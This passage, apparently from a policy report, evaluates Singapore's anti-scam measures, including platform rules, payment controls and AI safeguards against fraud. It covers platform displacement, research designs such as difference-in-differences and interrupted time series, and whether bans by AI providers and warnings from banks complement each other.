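The steepest fall in cases, 21%, came between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, before the mule restrictions, the bank holds, caning or the SIM limit. Losses fell by 17% in the second half of 2025 and then barely changed. The measures that began in 2026 therefore cannot have caused the 17.9% fall, though they may have kept losses from rising again. A few very large business email cases could also have hidden a continuing decline in other losses.

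The timing fits platform rules better, because the first codes came before the steepest fall. The police say the drop in cases on designated platforms "demonstrates the importance of upstream safeguards". But cases on those platforms fell by 14.1% in the first half of 2026, while all cases fell by 14.4%, so scams that did not involve a designated platform must have fallen slightly faster. That is hard to explain if the platform rules caused most of the fall.

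Cases that began on Facebook fell by 35.9% and those on Telegram by 2.1%, while cases on Carousell, an online marketplace, rose by 17.1%. Some scams may have moved from Facebook to Carousell, but a fad for Pokémon cards could also explain the rise, because scams involving the cards increased by 326 cases across all platforms, more than Carousell's whole increase of 227. TikTok is a stronger candidate for displacement. Its cases rose by 37.8% in 2025 as cases on the other main platforms fell, although TikTok's cases then fell in 2026.

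Events outside Singapore may also have contributed to its fall in cases. Macao News' *Telecom scams in Macao plummeted 35 percent in 2025* (2026) reports that phone and online scams there fell 35% to 810, compared with a 28% fall in Singapore in the same year. Raids on scam compounds, or a change in the offenders' choice of countries, could have reduced cases in both places. But losses rose by about 32% in Macao, where the average loss per case roughly doubled, and fell by about 18% in Singapore. Singapore's payment controls might explain this difference, but Macao has so few cases that a handful of large ones could account for it.

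### Designs that could separate the measures

The easiest way for a government to learn whether a measure works is to introduce it at some banks or in some regions first. An analyst can then use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in losses there with the change in places still waiting, as in the example of the kiosk limit. A government that introduces the measure everywhere on the same day can't make this comparison.

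Britain introduced name checks in stages, so an analyst could test their effect by comparing the firms that joined in October 2023 with those that waited until October 2024. However, from January 2024 firms were already preparing for the refund rule.

*Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (2025) tested several versions of this method on simulated data. The simulations assumed that nobody acts before the start date, that nobody switches between groups, and that the groups are of equal size. Fraud can break all three assumptions. Banks prepare in advance, offenders move their mule accounts to banks that have not yet tightened their checks, and the biggest banks often adopt checks first. Switching is especially misleading because it raises fraud at the comparison banks, which makes the measure seem more effective than it is. If a check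 removes ten frauds from one bank but six of them move to a comparison bank, the difference between the banks changes by 16, while the country has only four fewer frauds.

Even when a rule must start everywhere at once, an analyst can compare firms that it affects to different degrees. Britain's refund rule changed incentives less for firms in the earlier voluntary scheme, because they already refunded many of their own customers. Frontier Economics found that firms outside the scheme more often reported major new fraud controls. But some of those firms may have been catching up with the others, so the comparison does not isolate the rule's effect.

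An interrupted time series needs no comparison group. The analyst fits the trend before a measure begins and checks whether the level or slope changes afterwards. *Offline crime bounces back to pre-COVID levels, cyber stays high* applies this method to fraud and cybercrime in Northern Ireland around the pandemic, which had a clear starting date. The method would be harder to apply in Singapore, where the published figures give only a few half-yearly points and several measures began within months of each other. Monthly counts by type of fraud and payment route would help, particularly in assessing the SIM limit, which should affect phone scams much more than email fraud.

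A poorly chosen comparison can greatly overstate the rules' effect. For example, someone might compare official impersonation with business email compromise because platform and phone rules do not affect email. Losses to official impersonation fell to 0.68 times their earlier level, while business email compromise losses rose to 2.93 times theirs. This comparison would attribute a 77% reduction to the rules, but most of it would come from an unrelated surge in invoice fraud.

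Every design also needs data on losses through all payment routes, including cash and gold. In Singapore, cryptocurrency losses fell by S$49 million and all other losses fell by S$40 million, so there is no obvious sign of a switch between the two. But the police count a bank transfer to a fake cryptocurrency platform as a non-cryptocurrency loss, and they do not publish regular figures for valuables that victims hand over.

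Some studies have isolated a single measure. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* examined a warning message that a Danish bank sent to its clients. It found no significant effect using either difference-in-differences or regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of the cutoff for getting the message. The Ugandan trial did find a significant effect, perhaps because people learn more from practising for 18 minutes than from reading a message.

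The two results also differ in how easy an effect was to detect. In Uganda, the share of people reporting a loss over six months fell from 7.1% to 5.7%. A trial would need about 4,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. If only one person in 1,000 lost money, it would need about 350,000 people in each group to detect the same proportional fall. Evaluators of bank measures therefore need to use data from very large banks or concentrate on customers at high risk.

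None of these studies tested a safeguard in an AI model. To test one, a voice-cloning company could introduce a consent check in some countries before others, and police there could record whether reports of cloned voices fell. The company would also have to find out whether the blocked customers went to a competitor, to get the missing value of *r*.

### The case for each side, and for using both

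Supporters of AI safeguards can argue that the 4.3% is out of date. AI is getting cheaper and better, and offenders are using it in more of their work, so a safeguard that looks minor in the 2025 figures could matter a great deal in a few years.

That argument is right about *s* but leaves out *r*. The same progress that spreads AI among offenders also gives them more tools to choose from, including open-weight models that nobody can switch off. If *s* rises to 17% and *r* rises to 90%, a safeguard that blocks half of AI use prevents 0.9% of losses, the same as before. As AI use grows, safeguards would prevent a larger share of losses if fraud came to depend on abilities that only a few closely monitored models have.

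The best argument for payment controls is that they work whether or not the offender used AI. An analyst can see that money is going to a mule without knowing who wrote the message. Controls on bank transfers and cryptocurrency also apply where most of the money is lost. *Send to which account?* cites the Federal Trade Commission's finding that these two methods accounted for larger losses in 2024 than all other payment methods combined.

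But controls that could reach almost every fraud in principle may reach very few in practice, as the FBI's freezes did. They can also displace fraud to other payment routes and inconvenience many honest customers for each fraud they stop.

Each kind of measure can reduce or increase the effect of the other. If a safeguard and a freeze would each have stopped the same fraud, adding their effects counts it twice. Where the supply of mule accounts limits how much fraud a group can commit, making its messages less convincing may not prevent any.

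The two kinds of measure help each other most when one side has information that the other lacks. If an AI company passes on the names of the people a scam group is talking to, those people's banks can question payments that would otherwise look normal. Banning the group is then useful even if it doesn't stop the group permanently.

Companies and banks could test how much an earlier warning adds to an account ban without leaving any victim unprotected on purpose. Suppose a provider finds 400 people in conversation with scammers, and bank staff can call only 100 a day. The provider bans the scammers' accounts immediately, and the bank calls the 400 people in random order over four days. The difference in losses between the people reached on the first day and those reached on the fourth measures the benefit of the earlier warning.
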